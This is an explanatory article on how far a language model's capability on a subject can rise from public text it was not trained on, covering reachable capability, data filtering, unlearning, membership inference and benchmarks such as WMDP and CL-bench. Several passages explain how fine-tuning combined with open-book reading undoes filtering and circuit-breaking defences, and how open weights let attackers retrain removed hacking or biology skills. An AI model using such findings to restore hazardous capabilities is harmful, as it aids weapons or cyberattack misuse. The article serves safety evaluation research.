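# Bounding what a language model could learn from public text it was never trained on

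## What does it mean to bound what a model could learn?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It gains most of that ability in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the text in a very large corpus of web pages, books, papers and code. Some subjects barely appear in that corpus, and developers deliberately remove others, for instance because they could help someone build a weapon. The missing text usually stays public, so anyone who can use the model can give it the papers or train it on them. The model may then do much better on the subject than it did in the developer's tests. AI safety researchers want to know how much better, and whether anyone can put an upper bound on the improvement.

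### Where knowledge sits, and how a model comes to lack it

Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model has learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the Chinese developer's model, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further, while a closed model runs on its developer's own machines.

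A model can also use text that its weights do not hold, as long as the text fits into its context window, the input it can process at one time. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the window of Kimi K3's successor holds a million tokens (word fragments), which is enough for several long books. Learning from documents in the window, or in-context study, does not change the weights, so the effect ends when the documents leave the window.

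Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, and it changes the weights. Light fine-tuning uses a small corpus and a tiny fraction of pretraining's compute. To reduce compute further, people often freeze the original weights and train a small added set, called an adapter, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

A model can lack knowledge of a subject because its developers removed text about it before pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained near-identical models of 6.9 billion weights with and without text on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Developers can also filter later stages of training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its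 hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%. Maier writes that the new model keeps its predecessor's base and differs mainly in later training, so Moonshot probably didn't filter the pretraining text, and the model kept most of its hacking skill.

Unlearning trains a finished model further until it no longer shows knowledge it had acquired. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it to lower the score of a small open model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3% on a four-option biology test where guessing earns 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Researchers dispute whether such methods remove knowledge or only block access to it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,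 Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose a demanding standard, under which restoring a removed capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

The remaining gaps are unintentional. A paper may appear after the developer has collected the corpus, or exist in so few copies that the model retains almost nothing of it.

### Reachable capability

Let M be a model, D a stated corpus and B a stated budget of reading, training, tools and human effort. Call a procedure any recipe that starts from M, takes its text on the subject only from D, and costs no more than B. One procedure is to paste three papers into the context window and ask the question. Another is to train an adapter on the whole corpus for a day and then ask with the papers open. Fix a test, and let s(p) be the score that procedure p can expect on it. The reachable capability is then

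R(M, D, B) = the maximum of s(p) over all procedures p that M, D and B allow.

Procedures may not contain the test's answer key. Without that exclusion R would be 100% for every model, however useless.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a related concept, "accessible support", as the set of behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost every possible string of words some tiny probability. With unlimited tries it would eventually produce almost any string, so an evaluator learns nothing from knowing that a behaviour is possible in principle.

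R can only stay level or grow as D and B grow. If someone adds papers to the corpus or money to the budget, every old procedure remains available, and the best of a larger collection cannot be worse than the best of a smaller one. A particular procedure can get worse, since a hundred irrelevant papers may distract a model and overlong training can damage it, but R also covers procedures that ignore the new papers. This is a problem for anyone testing a model on release day, because if D is "everything public", it keeps growing after the test, and R for the same weights can rise but not fall.

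Any experiment runs only one procedure, or a few dozen, and the maximum, R, is at least as high as the best of them. Every experiment therefore gives a lower bound on R, apart from sampling error in the score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a benchmark of software flaws. With one setup, testers found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of one class of flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working routine, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its testing conditions describes only a test configuration.

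An upper bound has to hold for every procedure, including untried ones, so it needs an argument in addition to the scores. One option is to restrict which procedures count. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse by people, reasoning that if the testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a dangerous skill and still fail, attackers will probably fail too. They add that the argument is much weaker once the weights are public, because attackers then work on nearly the same footing as the testers. The argument also doesn't specify how hard the testers should try. Shah and colleagues would have them match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but concede that some further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear boundary.

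The other option is to argue from information. Anything that M's weights do not contain and M cannot work out must come from D, and B limits how much D can supply. In the extreme case where D contains nothing that bears on a question and M has no basis for inferring the answer, no procedure beats guessing, which would be a real ceiling. Both premises are hard to check for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Barnett and Thiergart point to in-context study as a particular difficulty, because a model that barely fails every component of a task might pick up what it lacks from the documents it is reading.

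### Elicitation and acquisition

When a model does better than it did in its first test, part of the gain may have nothing to do with new text. Elicitation brings out a capability that the weights already contain. Acquisition adds one from text they did not contain. The definition of R gives a way to write the two down. Let s₀ be the score as first tested, and let ∅ stand for a corpus with nothing on the subject, though general material such as practice questions in other fields is still allowed. Then

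R(M, D, B) − s₀ = [R(M, ∅, B) − s₀] + [R(M, D, B) − R(M, ∅, B)].

The first bracket is the elicitation part and the second is the acquisition part. If the first test fits within the budget, neither can be negative.

Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice exam on an obscure land tax, with four options per question, and there are forty papers on the tax. The budget is a day of computing and a week of one engineer's time. All the numbers below are invented.

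| Procedure | Text on the subject | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | none | 31% |
| Practice in the exam format, majority vote over several answers | none | 43% |
| Relevant paper in the context window | forty papers | 66% |
| Adapter trained on the papers, relevant paper also in the window | forty papers | 72% |

The engineer has shown that R is at least 72%, a gain of 41 points, and would provisionally attribute 12 of those points to elicitation and 29 to acquisition. Suppose a colleague then finds a prompt that reaches 55% without any papers. The gain is still 41 points, but the split becomes 24 for elicitation and 17 for acquisition. The estimate of what the model learned from the papers has dropped by 12 points, even though nobody reran the tests with papers. The acquisition estimate is one lower bound minus another, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what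 the model learned. The results in the table also don't rule out a procedure that scores 95%.

The split matters because the two parts probably require different amounts of data and computing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, stress that a model can start with the same score whether a capability is latent or absent. If it is latent, a little data and computing may be enough to surface it, even for someone with few resources. If it is absent, training has to supply the information, and the barrier is higher and more predictable. An upper bound would have to rely on that predictability.

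Their proposed measure, excess description length, adds up over the training examples how much worse the model predicted each answer just before training on it than the finished model predicts fresh answers:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's held-out loss, its average loss on answers it has not seen. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts; lower is better.) The total, in bits, estimates how much usable information moved from the data into the weights. Random answers give a figure near zero, since nothing learned from them helps with new ones. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model's early gains may come from learning the answer format, which a careless reader of the curve could mistake for a new capability.

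Some experimental evidence suggests that bringing out a behaviour a model already has takes a smaller change to the model than teaching it a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained adapters on Google's Gemma 3, updating only a fraction of each adapter's numbers. Updating 5% was enough to bring out expressions of distress, which the model was already known to produce. Getting it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. These are habits of speech, however, and factual knowledge may behave differently. The boundary between bringing out and teaching is also less sharp for facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the code numbers in a medical catalogue of symptoms. The strongest predictor of fast learning was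 whether the model already held a trace of the pairing too faint to show up in its ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on such a fact seems partly to bring out existing knowledge and partly to add new knowledge.

### Open weights and web search

The developer of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it and can watch what users ask, but loses both controls once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that users can modify open-weight models at will and that nobody can recall the copies. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning, they write, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Moonshot announced its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability together with a plan to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). After publication, anyone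 with suitable material can try to train the ability back in, so the 81% is weak evidence of what the model could learn to do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of worst-case fine-tuning (training a model to be as dangerous as possible, as a test) before release.

Web search raises the same issue without any training, because it expands D to most of the public internet. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well once the relevant abstract was in the context window. They also raise the objection that if the text is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a model that knows a subject may likewise search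 it better than one that does not. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### Measuring with harmless questions

Most experiments on hazardous subjects need a test that is safe to publish. The usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists wrote the questions about knowledge that is closely related to dangerous material or leads up to it, and left out anything sensitive. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts. To check the proxy, they held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as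 on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging, but a low score puts no limit on R because the test measures only the knowledge a model shows when tested.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options should score k + (1 − k)/4. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. By that formula, a score of 46% corresponds to knowing 28% of the answers, even though this method doesn't use the questions at all. Three language models given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%.

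O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, leaving a "robust" subset of 868. This may have removed some good questions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) shows that models sometimes succeed from the options alone by working out what the question must have been. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The scores in *Deep Ignorance* are consistent with the concern that good questions were lost. The unfiltered model beat the strongly filtered one by 24 points on the removed questions (73% to 49%), but by under 9 on the robust subset (43% to 35%). Filtering out biology should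 not have lowered scores on the removed questions so much if they had tested only guessing tricks.

Their second remedy is a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, which shows the model each option separately so that it can't compare them. The testers attach each candidate answer to the question and compute the probability the model assigns to its words, averaged over the answer's length so that short answers gain no advantage. They count the most probable candidate as the model's choice. This method could penalise a model that has learned the fact but would have worded it differently.

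O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered models did badly only because they lacked practice with the format. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, screened to exclude the filtered biology. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so lack of practice explained little of the difference. However, training the filtered models on documents deliberately filled with false biology often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score on such a test after training is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the material, unless training on a control corpus of false or irrelevant text fails to produce the same rise.

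## How can anyone tell that a model was never trained on a text?

In the invented land-tax exam, the engineer credited the forty papers with 29 points because the model did so much better with them than without. If the pretraining corpus already contained those papers, some of the 29 points may have come from the model recalling what it learned in training when it opened a paper. The exam would then measure recall, and it would be poor evidence of how much the model could learn from papers that are new to it.

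A low score without the papers doesn't prove that a model was never trained on them. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, distinguish facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but fails to recall, and report that leading models encode nearly all the facts tested. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, puts the figure at 95–98% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and adds that the models failed to recall a third of the facts without extra reasoning. A model that fails a closed-book exam when it answers quickly may therefore still have encoded the material. The encoding rate is probably lower for obscure subjects, but nobody can assume it is zero.

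### Dates and searches

The easiest check is to compare the text's date with the training cutoff, the date after which a developer says it collected no more text. Developers don't usually give an error rate for this date. A model may have seen text dated after the cutoff, because developers often continue training after pretraining, sometimes on newer material, and because a paper may circulate as a draft for months before its official date. Plenty of text from before the cutoff also never reaches the corpus, since no web crawl collects everything.

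If a developer has published the training corpus, anyone can search it. A match is close to proof that the training data contained the text, but finding no match is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, translations and summaries. How often the search misses these depends on the queries, so this check has no general error rate either. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, because even developers who release the weights commonly keep the corpus private.

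### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to do without the corpus. It guesses from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version computes the model's average loss on the text,

ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th of n tokens, and guesses "in training" if ℓ(x) is below some threshold. The trouble is that a model also predicts boilerplate well when it has never trained on that particular copy. Stronger methods correct for this with reference models. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, uses models trained with the text and models trained without it, and compares how probable the observed loss is under each condition:

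Λ(x) = p(ℓ(x) | x in training) / p(ℓ(x) | x not in training).

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled LiRA up to models of a billion weights, with reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens. Kimi K3 is 2,800 times larger than those models, and training a set of reference models at its size would be extremely expensive. Attacks that skip the reference models need less compute, but Hayes and colleagues call them brittle, with a success rate close to arbitrary.

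The attacks that need less compute had already done badly in a large test. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried the existing methods on models of 160 million to 12 billion weights. All the models had trained on the Pile, a public corpus, so the researchers knew which texts were in the training data. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. Duan and colleagues give two reasons. A model that makes few passes over a large corpus keeps only a faint trace of any one text, and the boundary between texts inside and outside the corpus is fuzzy, presumably because new writing repeats so much old writing. Small changes to a text also changed the attacks' results considerably.

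An attack this weak is nearly useless for showing that a text was not in training. Suppose it flags 8% of the texts that were in training and 5% of those that were not. If someone starts with even odds that a paper was in training and the attack does not flag it, the probability falls only from 50% to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.95), or 49%.

Pooling many passages makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on them. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined paragraph-level signals over whole documents and collections, and report the first successful attack of this kind on pretrained and fine-tuned language models. If paragraphs from the training data score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on some signal than other paragraphs, picking the higher scorer from one of each is right about 53% of the time. Averages over 900 independent paragraphs differ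 by 0.1 × √900 = 3 standard errors, so picking the higher average is right about 98% of the time. But pooling also magnifies every other difference between the two collections. If the comparison texts are newer or come from another field, the test may give a strong result that reflects the date or field rather than training. A clean comparison would require the same model trained without the disputed texts, and only the developer of a commercial model can produce that.

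Another approach is to ask the model directly. In a comment on the LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a user called djr describes giving a model only a paper's title and author list and asking for as many details as it can recall. A model whose cutoff predates the paper gets the same request, to show how much can be guessed from the title. For numerical data, testers can check whether a model reproduces the exact digits. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) audits 22 leading models for verbatim retrieval of published values on 12 benchmarks of molecular properties, because accuracy alone can't separate a predicted value from a retrieved one. A model that predicts a property should give a value close to the published one, while a model that keeps matching it to the last decimal place has probably stored it. These checks are good at detecting recall but poor at ruling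 it out, for the reason Calderon and Yona give.

### Material that could not have been in the corpus

Researchers can avoid having to investigate a model's training data by testing it on text that did not exist, or that nobody outside a laboratory had read, when training ended. Invented material is the clearest case, because if someone makes up a land tax and keeps the documents private, no corpus contains them. Once the test goes online, later models may train on it. An invented tax will still resemble real ones, because its author knows about them, so a model can guess some of the answers from general knowledge.

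Unpublished science has the same weakness. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) used four target molecules that three chemistry professors supplied from their groups' unpublished work. Three of Anthropic's Claude models each had one attempt to plan a route to each target, without access to the literature, and the professors reviewed the routes without knowing which model had written which. In two of the three laboratories' tests, several routes partly overlapped with reactions that the chemists had already tried or studied. Unless something leaked, the models could not have retrieved the groups' write-ups, but they could assemble steps from known chemistry, and in two of the tests they stayed with well-precedented reactions. Much of what the write-ups would have taught the models was therefore not new to them.

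### The protein-sequence probe

The most informative recent check, *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, November 2026), combines obscure material, a scrambled control and newly published material. It tests whether leading models learned from protein databases or only from what people write about proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings over a 20-letter alphabet, and public databases such as UniProt hold enormous numbers of these strings. Famous proteins are no use for this test because their sequences also appear in papers. Most leading models can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein, for example, but a great many papers print it.

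Tu therefore chose 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 families of unknown function. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers, and no protein shared 90% or more of its sequence with another protein in UniProt. Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model everything before the cut, asked for the next ten amino acids and scored only the first. Tu then repeated the test on a copy of each protein with its amino acids shuffled. A model that knows only which amino acids are common should score equally on both versions, so the gap between the two scores measures knowledge of real sequences.

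Claude Fable 5.2 got 54% right on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. The table gives this gap for selected models, including two trained only on protein sequences.

| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein model) | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein model) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
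| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest of 14 models from other developers) | 2.9 |

The other developers' models stayed near zero even where Tu could have them continue a raw sequence file without chat instructions, so an awkward prompt probably doesn't explain the difference. Tu also added 90 smaller families, some with as few as 20 proteins. Like the protein models, the latest Claude models did better on larger families, and they predicted sequences even in families with no papers. Reading about proteins seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

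The models could still have predicted the original 668 proteins by memorising their sequences. To test this, Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff, and that shared less than 50% of their sequence with any earlier relative. The latest Claude models still predicted them, so they must have learned regularities that carry over to new proteins. Tu concludes that their training included large numbers of protein sequences. The evidence for this is strong, but it comes from the models' behaviour and does not identify a particular database.

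The near-zero scores of the other models are weaker evidence. Tu set the models' thinking to its lowest level, and Dickson's figures suggest that quick answers can fail to reveal stored knowledge. The GPT-6 family showed almost no gap in Tu's probe, yet it evidently has some knowledge of proteins. Six days after Tu's update, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a partner laboratory made 322 small proteins that the models had designed, and 35 of them bound their intended target. Dedicated structure-prediction tools had helped to pick the candidates, so the result was not due to the models alone.

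### Recall or reasoning?

In this literature, folding a protein means predicting its three-dimensional shape from its sequence. In December 2026, Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* disputed the idea that general models were overtaking specialised ones at this. Ouyang had tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert could, and monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation. If the written reasoning names a known structure, recall is the likely explanation, but a model may also use a memorised structure without mentioning it. According to oaoage, OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of its benchmarks and that its models are weak at predicting whole structures from sequence.

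*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), a benchmark from the same week, tested 12 coding agents on the targets of CASP16, the 2024 round of a structure-prediction contest, and barred them from using auxiliary neural networks. The score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and averages the shares of the chain that lie within each of four set distances of their true position. The best agent, running Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without. With databases, the agents came close to the specialised program AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close structural match to copy from, but scored less than half of what it did where a search found no match. Many of the CASP16 answers have probably been public since the contest, so even the 24.1 may include some recall. Ouyang's scepticism about reasoning therefore looks broadly right, though the low score without databases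 also suggests that recall of whole structures is patchy.

Tu's and Ouyang's results are compatible. The August proteins rule out recall of those particular sequences, but not dependence on information in the weights about their distant relatives. A model can depend on that information without being able to work out a protein's shape from physical principles.

### Fragments

A model can also learn about a subject from fragments in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and trained on English documents, a few of which contained short passages of French. In one, an English speaker says he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The model learned enough from such passages that its developers could prompt it to produce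 basic French. A search for French documents would have found few or none, and a list of the documents' subjects would not have included French.

Rathi and Radford's experiments, which tried to keep medical knowledge out of small models, suggest that small fragments of text matter for learning facts as well as languages. For the largest of these models, removing whole medical documents was equivalent to cutting the compute spent on learning medicine about 30-fold. Removing individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred was equivalent to cutting it more than 7,000-fold. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have kept a document with only one listed term.

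"Never trained on" can therefore mean at least three things: that the corpus lacked the document, that it lacked the facts in the document, or that it lacked anything from which a model could infer those facts. A cutoff date or a corpus search can support at most the first claim. Tu's August proteins satisfy that claim, yet recent Claude models still predict them. The argument from information for an upper bound requires the third claim, which no available check can establish.

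Researchers can still measure how much the gap matters for a given test. They can give the model the questions without the documents, allow it extra reasoning and several attempts, and include a scrambled or invented control. The result is a lower bound on R(M, ∅, B), the best score the model can reach with no text on the subject. If the measured score stays at the level of guessing despite serious effort, most of any later gain with the documents probably comes from the documents. A score well above guessing means the model had some information about the subject before it received the documents, whatever its cutoff date.

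## How much can a model learn by reading while it works?

Once testers have a closed-book score they trust, they can give the model the documents and measure how much the score rises. The rise depends heavily on the task. Repeating an answer that the text states outright is easiest. Applying a new system of rules is harder, because the text gives the rules but not the answer to the case at hand. Gaining a skill is harder still. Someone who has just read the rules of chess can make legal moves but will lose nearly every game.

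Raw gains are awkward to compare across tests, since a model that starts at 80% has only 20 points left to gain. A fairer figure is the share of the gap that reading closes:

g = (open-book score − closed-book score) / (ceiling − closed-book score).

The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach with the text open. It is often below 100% because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys contain mistakes. In the invented land-tax exam, the model scored 43% after practice in the exam format and 66% with the relevant paper in its context window. If a tax lawyer with the same papers open scores 90%, and we use that as the ceiling, then g = (66 − 43) / (90 − 43) = 23/47, or about 49%.

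The value of g depends on the closed-book score and the ceiling used to calculate it. If the testers had used the 31% from the plain question as their closed-book score, g would have been 59%, so weak prompting in the closed-book test makes reading look more helpful. The colleague's better prompt, which reached 55% without any papers, would lower g to 31%, unless that prompt also helps when the model can read the papers. The lawyer's score is only a stand-in for the ceiling, so a model could beat it, which would put g above 100%.

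### Answers stated in the text

For the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that had a single answer experts would already know, and that laypeople would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the abstract was in the context window. These models were small and had not been trained as chat assistants, so finding and repeating a stated answer evidently takes little ability. Removing biology from the corpus leaves that ability intact, presumably because a model learns it from text on other subjects. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who could read the abstract, so the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine findings from several papers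 or notice that one of them was wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues could block this kind of reading with circuit-breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. As a model reads a text x, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations h(x). Circuit-breaking trains adapters at several layers towards two goals. On ordinary text, the new activations h′(x) should stay close to the old ones. On text about the unwanted subject, they should be at right angles to the old ones,

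h′(x) · h(x) ≈ 0,

so that later layers can no longer use the information they would normally find there. Filtered models with this treatment tended to miss the biology questions even when the answer was in front of them. Presumably they would also fail a doctor who pasted in a harmless paper on the same subject. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues see some value in leaving the ability to read alone: a developer could filter the subject out of training and then let only trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material.

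None of the defences survived fine-tuning combined with open-book access. Filtering alone had resisted long fine-tuning on biology text, while circuit-breaking failed quickly, even under fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning probably undid the scrambling, and the abstract then supplied the facts. A tester who tried reading and fine-tuning separately could wrongly conclude that a model with both defences was safe against both. This is a practical reason to define reachable capability over a joint budget of effort that an attacker can split between training and reading.

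### New rule systems

People mostly need to apply what a technical document says, rather than copy a sentence from it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench in February to test whether models can apply material that is new to them. It has 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each context. They invented some material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real material, such as historical events or scientific definitions, and took other contexts from niche or very recent sources. The average input is about 10,000 tokens and the longest is 65,000, so everything fits in the context window and the model doesn't have to search for anything.

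In one task, the model receives the manual for a fictional drone-delivery system. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and demands that the model use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. But its delivery plan left out the drone's number, its destination, and the airspace request that the manual requires. The response met only two of the four grading criteria.

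A task in CL-bench has about 17 such criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets every one. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and GPT-5.1 also had the highest score, 23.7%. If the ceiling is 100%, GPT-5.1 closed about 23% of the gap.

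A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, so the solving rate understates how much the models get right. Suppose, unrealistically, that a model meets each of 17 criteria independently with the same probability p. It then solves a share p¹⁷ of the tasks, so a solving rate of 23.7% corresponds to a p of about 92%, and a rate of 1% to about 76%. A model with the documents may therefore use most of what they contain and still fail most tasks, and a model without them may still meet many criteria, for example on format. An answer with one serious error is a failure for someone who needs a correct legal ruling, but it matters when setting an upper limit, because a second attempt or a correction from the user might turn it into a success.

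The models did best on tasks that involved finding and applying explicit legal or regulatory provisions. Every model solved more than 29% of these, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. The models did much worse at giving legal advice on a complicated situation, where Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower. They solved an average of only 11.8% of the tasks that required working out a law from experimental data or reasoning inside a simulated environment.

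Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. For every model, more than half of the failed answers ignored something in the documents, and at least 60% misapplied something (an answer could do both). Every model whose results they broke down by input length did worse on longer inputs. Extra reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Since the documents contained everything the tasks required, the failures came from how the models used the text. A better model, or a better procedure for the same model, could therefore score higher without new documents.

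Those scores date from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the study's leading ones. Newer versions don't always do better at this, since GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1, but they can also improve abruptly. On *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of unconventional scientific thinking, GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the problems on a single attempt and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% with one attempt and 50% with five. The 23.7% is therefore a poor estimate of what a current model can do with an unfamiliar rulebook, and it was never an upper limit.

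### Skills from books, examples and practice

The best-known attempt to teach a model a skill from a book is *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023). The language was Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a collection of translated sentences. They scored the translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference version. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials.

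*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested which parts of a grammar book help a model translate. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences with their translations, and hardly any from the grammatical explanations. If other skills are similar, the number of pages in a corpus is a bad guide to how much a model can gain from it. A literature that explains principles at length but contains few worked examples may add less than a short collection of solved problems. That is a guess from translation experiments with older models, however, and the better CL-bench scores on explicit legal provisions suggest that models can follow some written rules.

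Even a model that has seen no Kalamang in training has already seen translation and grammars of other languages. A harder test would use a skill from a field entirely missing from the training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) comes close to this with a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, which should contain nothing about digital computers.

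The researchers gave a series of such models a few functions in the programming language Python as examples, then tested them on problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. Each model had 100 tries at each problem and needed only one correct program to solve it. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

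As a control, Levine and colleagues trained twins with the same architecture on web text, which includes plenty of code. The twins did far better on the same kind of test, so most of their advantage must have come from training. Some of it may come from bad scans in talkie's training text. In a separate experiment, old books transcribed by conventional software gave only 30% of the training efficiency of human transcriptions, and simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. But talkie performs much like its twin on basic tests of language and numbers, so poor scans are unlikely to explain such a large difference in programming. The date filter also let through some later text, from which talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. That text could only have helped it with Python, so it doesn't weaken the finding that talkie did badly.

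Talkie's results suggest that the value of reading depends on what a model already knows. *Deep Ignorance* removed one part of biology from the training data and left the rest of science mostly in place, and its models could read an abstract without trouble. Talkie's training data had nothing about computing, and the model could do little with a page of code. A wide gap in the training data may therefore protect better against in-context study than a narrow one, although it also makes the model less useful. The experiment doesn't show how much better, because the models saw only a handful of functions rather than a textbook, and performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

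A model can also improve by practice, if it keeps notes on what worked. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures this with a fairly obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. The model has the full rulebook and plays ten times. Only the last two games count, and Epoch AI takes the better of them. Software summarises older text when the context window fills up, so a model has to rely on these summaries and its own notes for lessons from earlier games. To separate practice from everything else, Epoch AI repeats the test with two games in total and subtracts:

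learning score = S(10 games) − S(2 games).

The rulebook is available in both runs, so the difference reflects practice and not the reading of the rules.

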